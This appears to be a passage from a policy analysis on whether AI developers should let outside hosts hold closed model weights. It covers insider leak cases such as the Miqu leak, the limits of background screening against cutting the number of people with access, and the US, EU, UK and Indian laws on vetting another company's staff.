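TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported in spring 2025 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported on-premises deployment of its latest models. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, had no on-premises version either. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI has since rented computing from other cloud companies. Neither statement covers what the two developers might agree to privately in late 2026, so a buyer should ask both for their current position.

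OpenAI has made two notable exceptions. In January 2025 it announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory where staff commonly hold security clearances. In August 2025 it published the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, under a licence that allows commercial use, so a company can run them on its own servers without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI's public record is therefore consistent with the view in this section, because the closed model went to a site with cleared staff and the weights that anyone can host are no longer secret.

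Weights are not safe just because their developer keeps them in-house. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker mentions that some developers' weights are still stored on researchers' own laptops. A developer with this problem should fix it before refusing, on security grounds, to let a well-run bank host its weights.

### What refusal costs customers

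Some organisations cannot send their data to a remote service. Holders of classified information are the clearest case, but they normally have cleared staff, so a rule against unvetted hosts would not exclude them. Private companies may face laws on where personal or financial data can go, or contracts that forbid them to share a client's documents. Many of these restrictions concern the country or the recipient of the data, and a data centre run by the developer in the same country might satisfy them, but others leave the company's own premises as the only option.

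The number of companies in that position may be fairly small. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that some companies had found they could not move certain data to the cloud. He did not expect most business use of generative AI to stay on companies' own premises in the long run. If he is right, a developer could refuse by default and examine the few remaining requests individually, perhaps offering sealed hardware where it judged the protection strong enough.

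Customers who are refused a frontier model on their own premises can turn to open-weight models, which have no secret weights to expose. Before Google offered Gemini on premises, Dekate's clients were using models such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek. He saw nothing wrong with that, but said companies that needed safety features and legal protection from a supplier were "out of luck". Refusal puts these companies at a real disadvantage.

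A rival developer with weaker rules is a more serious problem. If Anthropic refuses a bank and a competitor sends it an equally capable closed model, Anthropic loses the sale and the public is no safer. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one developer stops alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and it has made some of its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Refusing unvetted hosts would also work better if all developers did it, although a single developer that refuses at least keeps its own weights off those hosts' premises.

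### Does the open-model lag limit the damage?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On this estimate, a thief who steals a new closed model gains roughly four months over someone who waits for a free download. A host may keep the same model for two years, and for most of that time an insider would risk prison to copy a model no better than those the public can already download.

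The EU code reflects a similar idea by exempting a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google offers on its connected server, has very probably fallen behind the best open models. If so, the code may no longer require Google to protect the model's weights, though Google still has good commercial reasons to do so.

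As a compromise, a developer could keep each new model in its own data centres at first and offer it to hosts once open models had caught up. The bank would always be several months behind, but a night-shift worker who stole the weights would give an attacker nothing more capable than what was already free to download. The developer would, however, have to compete with free models of similar quality, so its advantage would lie in support, guarantees and ease of use.

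The estimate is an average over many kinds of task, so open models could be level in mathematics and a year behind in biology. The gap could also widen if the companies that publish their models' weights stopped publishing those of their strongest models.

The four-month argument that an ordinary theft is minor is weakest for models with restricted cyber capabilities. Some developers now sell a general version that refuses advanced hacking requests and let only approved organisations use the full capabilities. Defenders among those organisations can then find and repair weaknesses in widely used software before attackers have an equally capable tool. If an insider leaks the weights in the first week, attackers get the tool at the same time as the defenders, who lose the four-month head start that restricted access was meant to give them.

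The harm could also outlast the lag between a stolen model and open ones. A zero-day is a software flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about, and RAND reported prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single one. An earlier RAND study, from 2017, found that a typical zero-day stayed hidden for five years after its discovery. Someone who used a stolen model to collect 50 zero-days in four months could keep exploiting many of them after open models had caught up. RAND regarded an attacker with 50 zero-days as a different kind of problem from one with two, because the attacker with 50 could defeat several layers of defence in turn. Once defenders have equally capable models, they will probably find the same flaws sooner than in the past, but many organisations would still be slow to install the fixes.

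Anthropic's current policy offers little guidance on this case, since none of the capability thresholds in version 3.4 concerns hacking. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a field that needed further study and might require different levels of access for different users. A developer that already decides which organisations may use a model's full cyber abilities would contradict itself by giving the weights to a host without asking who administers the server. The developer could refuse the bank for now and reconsider once an open-weight model matches its own on the restricted tasks, regardless of average scores on other benchmarks.

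## How often insiders leak, and whether screening catches them

There is very little evidence on how often host staff leak, though developers that demand screening, seal their servers or refuse hosts altogether assume it is often enough to justify these measures. The only publicly known leak of model weights by a host's employee involved a model from Mistral, one of the developers whose hosts can read the weights.

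### The Miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the language model "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. An anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day. The model had 70 billion weights, and the files held a quantised version, which stores each weight at lower precision so that the model can run on cheaper machines. At five bits each, the weights take up about 44 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick.

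The uploader did not name a developer, but users soon suspected Mistral. VentureBeat reported that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and that a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests by users. In one test, only GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did better. Some users thought Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, since the company often released models without announcing them.

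Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation on 31 January by writing on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. To start work quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had built the model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published. A watermark can help trace a copy, but Mensch did not say whether this one had led Mistral to the customer. He did not name the customer or the employee.

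Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Mensch instead suggested on the model's page that the uploader "might consider attribution". Users thanked him in the discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, and asked for the full-precision weights. One said people had already converted the leaked files back to a 16-bit format several times. This makes further training easier but does not restore the lost precision.

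Another user asked for the model's removal in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Hobbyists also built new models from the leaked weights. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes one with 103 billion weights, made by interleaving the original model's layers with copies of themselves. Even if Mistral had wanted the model back, a removal request would have come too late to stop it from spreading.

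The leak probably did Mistral little harm, because the model was already out of date. Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly", so the employee may not have had to get past any security. Nothing is publicly known about the employee's background. Mensch's description suggests that the employee wanted to share an impressive model, and a search for convictions or debts would probably not have flagged such a person. Clear instructions, or giving the files to fewer people, might have helped more than screening.

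Mistral finished the main training of this model on the day it released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so the leak came within about four months, from a group Mensch described as a few customers. A single case that became known because of the leak cannot establish how often leaks happen, though the rate would be alarming if this case were typical. A host that pays for a current closed model would presumably guard it better.

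### Few known cases, and few hosts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by more than 100 experts, states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This can be true despite the Miqu leak, because the review mentions "theft or leakage" as separate ways for closed weights to get out, and Miqu fits the second. A customer's employee, who apparently had the files legitimately, published them without permission. Some people would still call that theft, as one Hugging Face user did, and the result for the developer is the same because strangers have the weights.

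In a similar, earlier leak in March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model on 4chan about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers. The source was probably one of the recipients rather than a company hosting the model commercially.

No confirmed theft of a closed model's weights appears to have become public between December 2025 and October 2026. In January 2026, however, a court in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, says prosecutors presented evidence that more than 1,000 files left Google's systems, many between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and networks that Google uses to train large models, but Ding was not accused of taking a model's weights. He used his ordinary login and approved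 tools, and he secretly worked with Chinese technology companies while still at Google.

In April 2026, a small group in a private Discord chat used Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous to release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The group reached the model by combining that person's access with a guess about its online location. They could send it requests, but there is no report that they copied the weights. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The case is undecided, and the charge does not concern weights.

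The lack of confirmed thefts would be more reassuring if many hosts had held closed weights for a long time. Gemini has been available on premises only since August 2025, and neither Mistral nor Cohere says how many customers hold unpublished models. Suppose hosts had accumulated 100 years of hosting between them without a known leak, such as 50 hosts for two years each. Even if the true risk were 3% per host per year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no leaks (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That record therefore could not rule out a risk high enough to make a leak likely among a few hundred hosts, and it would miss any leaks that nobody noticed.

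### Bribery at Coinbase

Companies have much more experience with insiders who steal customer data than with insiders who steal model weights. The two kinds of data differ, but people who steal customer records have similar jobs to the staff who could steal weights, and face similar temptations.

Criminals bribed overseas support agents of Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' account details. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and trick the customers into sending them cryptocurrency. Coinbase said in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that the agents had not exposed any passwords, private keys or funds. It refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. The theft affected 69,461 people and went back to December 2024, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase admits data breach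 affected 69,000 customers*. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

Coinbase's security chief, Philip Martin, told Fortune (2025) that all the agents involved worked in India and that the company fired them immediately. Some worked for TaskUs, an American outsourcing firm. A court filing alleges that a TaskUs employee was the key conspirator, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

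Screening before hiring would probably have missed these agents. Coinbase did not say that any of them had a criminal record or a false identity. teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center* points to low pay, typically $500 to $700 a month. A $50,000 bribe would equal about six to eight years of those wages. A credit check can identify people with heavy debts, but an offer that large could tempt people with none. System administrators usually earn more than call-centre staff, but a buyer might also pay more for a frontier model than for customer records.

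Monitoring worked better at Coinbase, though it did not stop the scheme in time. In *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*, Paganini (2025) says the company had noticed support staff opening data without permission in earlier months and had dismissed those involved. Coinbase also told affected customers, in a letter titled *Notice of Data Breach*, that it had discovered the improper access through its own monitoring. The company seems to have recognised the incidents as one campaign only after the ransom demand arrived in May 2025.

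Monitoring would have less time to catch a theft of model weights. The Coinbase thieves needed data on tens of thousands of people, so their agents took records repeatedly. An administrator stealing a model needs to copy it only once, so security staff who investigated an alarm the next morning would be too late.

### An old conviction and a stolen identity

A criminal-record check would have been more useful to Opexus, a Washington company that supplies record-keeping software to American government agencies. In 2023 and 2024 it hired twin brothers who had both pleaded guilty in 2015 to offences that included conspiring to break into State Department computers. Opexus dismissed them in an online meeting in February 2025. Federal prosecutors charged the brothers that December, alleging that one of them still had a working account after the dismissal and used it within the hour to delete about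 96 databases of government information.

A full criminal-record search or an internet search for the brothers' names would have found the convictions. The seven-year search that CIP-004 requires of power-grid companies might have missed them, since seven years back from 2023 only reaches 2016. A developer that copied the seven-year limit into a licence could approve an administrator with an older conviction for the offence it feared. Some laws restrict the use of old convictions, so the developer may not be able to ask for a search with no time limit.

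Opexus could also have prevented the damage without any background check, by closing both accounts before the meeting.

Some North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under other people's names, mainly to earn money for their government, and some steal data as well. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans. Chapman kept laptops at her home that the employers had sent to their supposed American staff, and the workers controlled them from abroad.

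The security-training company KnowBe4 described in 2024 how it had hired one of these workers. It interviewed him four times by video, checked his references and ran a background check, which found nothing because he was using the identity of a real American with a clean record. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 caught him only when his new laptop began loading malicious software.

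KnowBe4 could have caught the impostor by asking him to bring his identity document to an office and collect the laptop in person. More extensive record searches would not have helped, because they would have examined the person whose identity he was using. For a host, an in-person check would be most useful with outsourced administrators who log in remotely. Technicians who enter the data centre are seen in person, but a managed-service provider may never have met its night-shift staff. A certificate that lists "identity verified" should therefore state whether somebody checked the document in the person's presence.

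### What studies of insiders found

Individual cases show which check might have worked, but not how often such checks work. The best-known studies of insiders' backgrounds come from CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service, but they cover incidents between 1996 and 2002.

*Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents involving 26 insiders. About 27% of the insiders had a previous arrest, and financial gain was a motive in about four-fifths of the cases. *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in which insiders damaged systems or data. About 30% of those insiders had a previous arrest, and more than four-fifths acted at least partly out of revenge. Most held technical jobs, and most had a setback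 at work beforehand, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager.

These figures suggest that most insiders who cause serious harm would pass a criminal-record check. They do not show that people with records are more dangerous, because arrests are common in the United States. Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that about 30% of Americans had been arrested by age 23, not counting minor traffic offences. If insiders who steal are about as likely to have been arrested as honest staff, rejecting applicants who have been arrested would not reduce the risk per person, because the people hired instead would be just as likely to steal.

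If an employer rejects everyone with a criminal record and fills the posts from the remaining candidates, the risk per person falls by 1 − (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), where *a* is the share of future leakers who have a record and *b* is the share of all candidates who have one. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the reduction is about 22%. If *b* is 20%, it is 12.5%. It reaches 30% only if no honest candidate has a record. An employer that looks only for relevant convictions, such as fraud or hacking, would turn away fewer honest people but would also miss more future leakers.

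Theft of weights is probably more like theft of designs or source code than like sabotage or bank fraud. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues at CERT, 2011) examined 48 cases of that kind and described two typical patterns. In one, an employee feels entitled to work they helped to produce and takes it to a new job. In the other, an ambitious person recruits colleagues and steals for a new business or a foreign organisation. Ding's case resembles the second pattern, except that he seems to have copied the files alone. A criminal-record check would reveal neither motive, though an employer might notice an undeclared second job.

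Verizon's annual breach report has a far larger sample, with 12,195 confirmed breaches in the 2025 edition, but less information about the people involved. Suppliers, service providers and other outside companies played a part in 30% of those breaches, up from 15% the year before. That figure includes attacks through flaws in suppliers' software, so it does not show that contractors' staff are less honest than employees. Verizon finds that insiders who misuse their access mostly do it for money, but it does not report how many had criminal records or had passed screening.

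All these samples leave out many insiders. CERT relied on cases that reached investigators, which excludes thefts that companies handled quietly or never discovered. Verizon relies on data that organisations choose to send it. The samples also leave out people whom employers rejected after a check, who never had the opportunity to steal, so the studies may underestimate how well screening works. A better test would compare leaks among screened and unscreened administrators with the same access, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

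### Leaks by people with clearances

Government clearance investigations are much more extensive than any screening a host could buy, and some people who pass them still leak. Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access at the US National Security Agency, gave classified documents to journalists in 2013. Harold Martin, another contractor with a clearance, took secret material home for about twenty years before his arrest in 2016, and periodic reviews evidently did not stop him.

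Jack Teixeira's job was the closest to that of a host administrator. He maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit, held a Top Secret clearance and posted classified documents in a Discord chat group. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his superiors knew he had behaved suspiciously, including by reading intelligence he did not need for his work, but did not report everything they knew. He appears to have wanted to impress his online friends, and the motive of Mistral's over-enthusiastic leaker may have been similar. An investigator who looks for debts and foreign contacts could easily miss that kind of motive.

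These cases don't show that clearances are useless. About four million Americans hold one, and only a few are known to have leaked on this scale. The rate might be higher without the investigations, but this is hard to measure because there is no comparable group of uncleared people with the same access. A developer can still conclude that a check as thorough as a clearance leaves some risk, and that supervisors need to act on worrying behavior they see after someone starts work.

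### Screening people or removing their access

An invented example shows how much a developer might gain from screening and how much from cutting the number of people with access. A developer has 200 hosts, and each has 15 administrators who can read the weights, which makes 3,000 people. Each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. This works out at about 0.15% per host, less than a third of the 0.5% in the earlier illustration of refusal. If every person's chance is independent of the others', the probability of at least one leak in a year is

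1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

If screening cuts each person's risk by 30%, the probability falls to about 19%. If each host instead cuts access from 15 people to four without screening anyone, 800 people remain in total and the probability falls to about 8%. The table also gives the chance of at least one leak over five years, assuming nothing else changes.

| Measure | People with access | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in five years |
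|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26% | 78% |
| Screening that removes 30% of the risk | 3,000 | 19% | 65% |
| Four people per host | 800 | 8% | 33% |
| Both | 800 | 5% | 24% |

Screening would have to remove about 73% of the risk to be as effective as the smaller access list. Nothing in the CERT studies suggests that criminal-record checks remove nearly that much, and even 30% looks optimistic. In-person identity checks and a search for undeclared jobs could reduce the risk further, but nobody has measured by how much.

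The percentages in the table depend heavily on the starting rate, which is invented. If each person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak among the 3,000 administrators would be 3%, and the developer might reasonably do nothing more. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 95%. Cutting every host's list to four would still leave it at 55%, and the developer would do better to seal its servers or refuse most hosts. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the totals, because a smaller list lowers the risk more than a 30% reduction does at any of these rates.

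The calculation's weakest assumption is that insiders leak independently of one another. Criminals who have bribed one administrator at a shared outsourcing firm can ask for introductions to colleagues who serve other hosts, so leaks may come in groups. If the average risk per person stays the same, grouping makes it less likely that a year has any leaks, but more likely that a year with leaks has several. When all hosts hold identical weights, the first leak does most of the damage, so a group of leaks would hurt a developer more if it gave each host a different model or a differently fine-tuned version.

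The calculation also assumes that the four people who keep access are no riskier than the eleven who lose it. They might be riskier, because the host would keep its most skilled administrators, who know best how to hide a copy. A criminal could also concentrate on bribing those four. But with only four people, the host could check each one's identity in person and review every login.

A host that runs its model around the clock might struggle with only four people allowed to open the weight files, especially if it also used two-person control. It could let other staff restart the server and replace parts at night without giving them the keys to those files. One of the four would then have to be on call for the rare fault that requires opening them.

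## What a developer may lawfully ask about another company's staff

A host with only four people on its access list could check each one closely, but the developer could not, because it does not employ them. Laws on background checks generally assume that an employer is checking its own worker. The employer explains the check, gets permission where required, and lets the worker answer a bad result before acting on it. The bank in the earlier example would do this for its own four administrators, and the outsourcing firm and its subsidiary abroad would do it for the other eight. The developer can usually receive only a certificate that a named person has completed the agreed checks.

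A developer could ask for the full results of a technician's background check, and in some places the technician could lawfully agree to share them. But a developer that holds the technician's criminal record has to protect it, justify keeping it and perhaps defend a decision based on it.

### Background reports in the United States

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act governs reports that employers buy from screening agencies. These reports may cover criminal records and past jobs as well as credit. An agency may release one only for a purpose the Act permits. "Employment purposes" qualifies, but the Act defines it as evaluating someone for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention "as an employee". The bank has this purpose for its own staff and the outsourcing firm has it for its technicians, but the developer has it for neither group. An agency may also release a report on the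 written instructions of the person it describes, so a developer could obtain a report on a technician who gave those instructions.

Before ordering a report, the employer must tell the person in a document that contains nothing else, so a consent clause in an employment contract is not enough. It must also get written permission. An employer that intends to reject, demote or dismiss someone because of the report must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights. After the decision, it must send a second notice that names the agency and explains how to dispute errors. The Act sets no fixed wait between the two notices, but many employers allow five business days. This gives the person time to point out mistakes, since agencies sometimes confuse people with similar names.

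These steps are another reason a licence should govern only access to the weights, not the person's job. A clause that demanded dismissal within a day of a bad result would push the host into breaking the Act. If a repeat check raises a concern about an existing administrator, the host can suspend their access and keep them on full pay while they respond.

Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions, so a background-check agency may report hacking convictions from 2015, like those of the twins at Opexus. Some states are stricter. California generally stops agencies from reporting a conviction more than seven years after the case ended or the person left prison or parole.

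California's Fair Chance Act (Government Code section 12952) bars employers with five or more employees from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. An employer that then finds a conviction must consider how serious it was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. It may withdraw the offer only if the conviction has a direct and adverse bearing on the job, and must first give the applicant at least five business days to reply. A fraud conviction would probably bear on a job with access to secret weights, but one for drink-driving probably would not. A licence therefore cannot require a Californian host to reject everyone with a record.

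New York City's Fair Chance Act covers employers with four or more workers. These employers must finish their other checks and make a conditional offer before they look at criminal history. To reject someone over a conviction, they must apply the factors listed in state law, explain their reasoning in writing and hold the job open for at least five business days. The law also protects current employees and independent contractors, so a host cannot avoid the procedure by screening people who already work for it.

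Both laws make an exception where another law requires the check or bars people with certain convictions. A developer's licence does not qualify because it is a private contract. Under California's regulations, a firm that evaluates conviction history on an employer's behalf also counts as an employer. A developer that read the records and chose who passed could therefore take on an employer's duties towards the other company's staff, so it has good reason to ask only for the certificate.

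California and New York City also restrict credit checks, but exempt some jobs. California exempts jobs with access to valuable secret business information. New York City exempts jobs that give regular access to trade secrets or the ability to change the digital security systems that protect a company's networks. Most administrators who can read a closed model's weights would fall under one of these exemptions.

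Rejecting a named person can expose a developer to a discrimination claim, even if another company employs that person. In *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a hospital could be liable for sex discrimination after it blocked a male nurse from working for female patients, although the patients, not the hospital, employed him. Later courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning extends. A developer that used its veto mainly against people with foreign names could face a similar claim, so it should record a specific reason for each refusal.

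### Terms that admit only US citizens

A developer worried about foreign espionage might want only American citizens to have access to its weights. Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code forbids employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship when hiring or dismissing people. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. The ban doesn't cover workers on temporary visas, such as the H-1B visa common among IT staff, although they are still protected against discrimination by national origin.

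Employers may restrict a job to citizens only when a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or when the Attorney General determines that the restriction is essential for doing business with a government body. A defence contractor that runs a model under a Pentagon contract requiring citizens may lawfully limit the work to them. A manufacturer that runs the same model for quality control may not, even if the developer's licence requires it, because a private company's licence is not one of these exceptions.

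Honda Aircraft, a business jet maker, paid a civil penalty of $44,626 in a 2019 settlement with the Justice Department, which had found at least 25 job advertisements that unlawfully required a particular citizenship status. The company had misread export rules, which let an employer share controlled designs without a licence with permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, as well as with citizens. A developer that simply prefers citizens has no comparable rules to cite.

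A host might try to comply with the clause by keeping its permanent residents on the payroll but moving them away from the model. Section 1324b covers hiring, dismissal and paid recruitment, so a transfer on the same pay may fall outside it. But some federal courts read an 1866 civil-rights law as forbidding private employers from giving non-citizens worse contract terms. The developer would do better to drop the clause than to rely on a possible gap in section 1324b.

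### Criminal records and consent in the European Union

Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows organisations to process data on criminal convictions only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An employer has to find that authorisation in national law, which differs between member states, because a licence cannot supply it.

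Consent is rarely a valid legal basis for these questions under the GDPR, because a person must be free to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer. A technician who would lose the night shift by refusing has even less choice.

The rules also apply when the result is passed on by telephone. In *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024), a television production company had asked a Finnish court to tell it orally about a contestant's criminal history. The EU's Court of Justice held that reading out information from a file is processing too.

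Some hosts have a stronger legal basis. The EU's directive on critical entities requires member states to let designated operators, such as power companies, request background checks on people in sensitive roles, including those with remote access to control systems. These checks cover identity and relevant criminal records. This part of the directive does not apply to banks, so the bank would need a basis in national law. The bank's outsourcing firm may already have a duty to check its staff, because a 2024 EU cybersecurity regulation requires managed-service and data-centre providers to verify backgrounds where the role requires it. That duty is subject to other applicable law, including Article 10.

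The list of names is easier to justify. A host can argue that it has a legitimate interest in telling the developer who can access the weights, as long as it informs those people, sends no more than the developer needs, and deletes each entry once it is no longer needed. If the developer is in the United States, the host must also use an approved route for the transfer, such as the EU's standard contractual clauses.

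#### France

French employers may ask candidates only for information with a direct and necessary link to the job. A private employer cannot order a criminal record itself. The worker requests an extract called bulletin no. 3, which lists certain bans and only the more serious convictions, mainly those with prison sentences of more than two years without suspension. A short sentence for copying an employer's files would not normally appear. The French data-protection authority lets an employer look at the extract where the job justifies it, but not keep a copy unless a law provides for that. The employer can note that it saw the extract, and the developer's certificate would be based on that note.

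Companies with at least 50 employees must inform their elected staff committee about their recruitment methods and consult it before introducing ways to monitor staff. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. The committee cannot veto a measure, but a court can suspend one if the employer skipped the consultation.

#### Germany

German employers may likewise ask only about convictions relevant to the post, such as fraud for a bookkeeper. The worker can order a certificate of good conduct from the federal register, and a private employer receives it from the worker, not the register. The certificate generally leaves out a first fine of up to 90 days' income. Employers have little reason to collect credit reports, except for posts involving money or similar trust.

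A German works council, where the staff have elected one, has more power than its French counterpart. The employer needs its agreement for staff questionnaires, general criteria for selecting staff, and technical systems that can monitor behaviour, which would include those that keep detailed login records for two-person control. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board decides. The Federal Labour Court held in 2017 that an automated comparison of employees' names with EU terrorism lists did not need the council's agreement under the rule on monitoring, so the name check a company might run because of Cohere's restrictions is easier to introduce than a questionnaire about convictions. Where the council's agreement is needed, it may delay a developer's screening clause.

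### Basic checks in the United Kingdom

An employer in England or Wales can normally ask an IT administrator only for a basic check from the Disclosure and Barring Service, the government body that issues criminal-record certificates. A basic certificate shows unspent convictions, which a person must still declare if asked. A standard check also shows many spent convictions, but it is available only for posts listed in a 1975 order. System administration is not on the list, although an administrator might qualify through another role, such as certain regulated jobs in finance. The value of the model weights does not make an administrator eligible for a standard check, and neither does a clause in the licence.

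Many convictions become spent quickly. A prison sentence of up to one year is spent one year after it ends, and most sentences of one to four years are spent four years after they end. An administrator who served ten months for breaking into a former employer's network could have a clean basic certificate little more than a year later. An employer that tried to get around this by making workers request and hand over their own police files would commit an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018.

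The British data-protection regulator counts information that a person has no convictions as criminal-offence data. A certificate stating that a named technician has "no convictions" would therefore give the developer the kind of data it was trying to avoid. A safer certificate would state only that the technician completed the screening required by the licence on a given date, and the host would keep the other details.

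Nationality is a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010, so a term limiting access to British citizens would normally be unlawful unless legislation required it. The Act also protects workers whom one firm supplies to another, so a bank that turned away an outsourced technician because of their nationality could be liable even though it doesn't employ the technician.

### Checks on a night shift in India

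India is a common location for outsourced IT work, and the bank's three night technicians could well work there. Private employers in India have no national criminal register to search. Passport offices issue police clearance certificates for people moving abroad, which doesn't help with a technician who works remotely from Pune. Local police in many states will verify an employee on request, but practice and speed vary. Screening agencies also search online court records by name. These searches can miss a case if the court spelled the name differently, and can return records of dozens of other people if the name is common.

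An agency can verify other facts more easily by visiting an address, confirming a degree with the university and telephoning former employers. Many salaried workers also have an account with the provident fund, a compulsory retirement savings scheme whose records show which companies paid in and when. With the worker's cooperation, the employer can check these records for invented or overlapping jobs, which may be more informative than a court search. India's Supreme Court restricted private companies' use of Aadhaar, the national identity number, in 2018, so an employer should accept other documents when it checks identity in person.

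India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets an employer process personal data without consent for employment purposes or to protect itself from loss, and gives preventing corporate espionage and protecting trade secrets as examples. This exception applies to the employer, which here is the outsourcing firm's subsidiary. The developer is a foreign company two contracts away, so it may not be able to use the same exception to collect the files. Under rules published in November 2025, most of the Act's duties begin in May 2027.

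### Export control and nationality

No published American rule currently restricts access to closed weights by nationality, though one briefly existed on paper. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control, numbered 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence for export to any destination. It excluded published weights, and closed models trained with less computing power than the largest published model. BIS believed that no model yet met these criteria.

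Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations, however, and the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transfers of weights against it. That advice is now out of date because an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 removed class 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the interim rule also removed a provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

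The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, and a server with eight H200 chips has about 127,000, or roughly 1% of that. The test depends on where the customer is headquartered, whatever an administrator's nationality. A host in Singapore, Malaysia or Brazil may still need a licence to import the chips.

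The government can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on 12 June 2026 barred every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the two models off for everyone.

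A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, a letter seen by Reuters confirmed that exporting either model no longer required a licence. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says that Mythos nevertheless stayed limited to approved American institutions. The accounts are compatible if Anthropic kept restricting Mythos after the legal requirement ended.

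National Law Review also notes that the government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal. A host therefore cannot rule out a similar letter about its own model by reading the regulations, and has to ask the developer. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the June settlement concerned only those two models, so the government could do the same to another. It also mentions a presidential memorandum that offers AI companies government help with vetting personnel. That might eventually help a developer check its own engineers, but it is not clear that the offer would cover a manufacturer's storage team.

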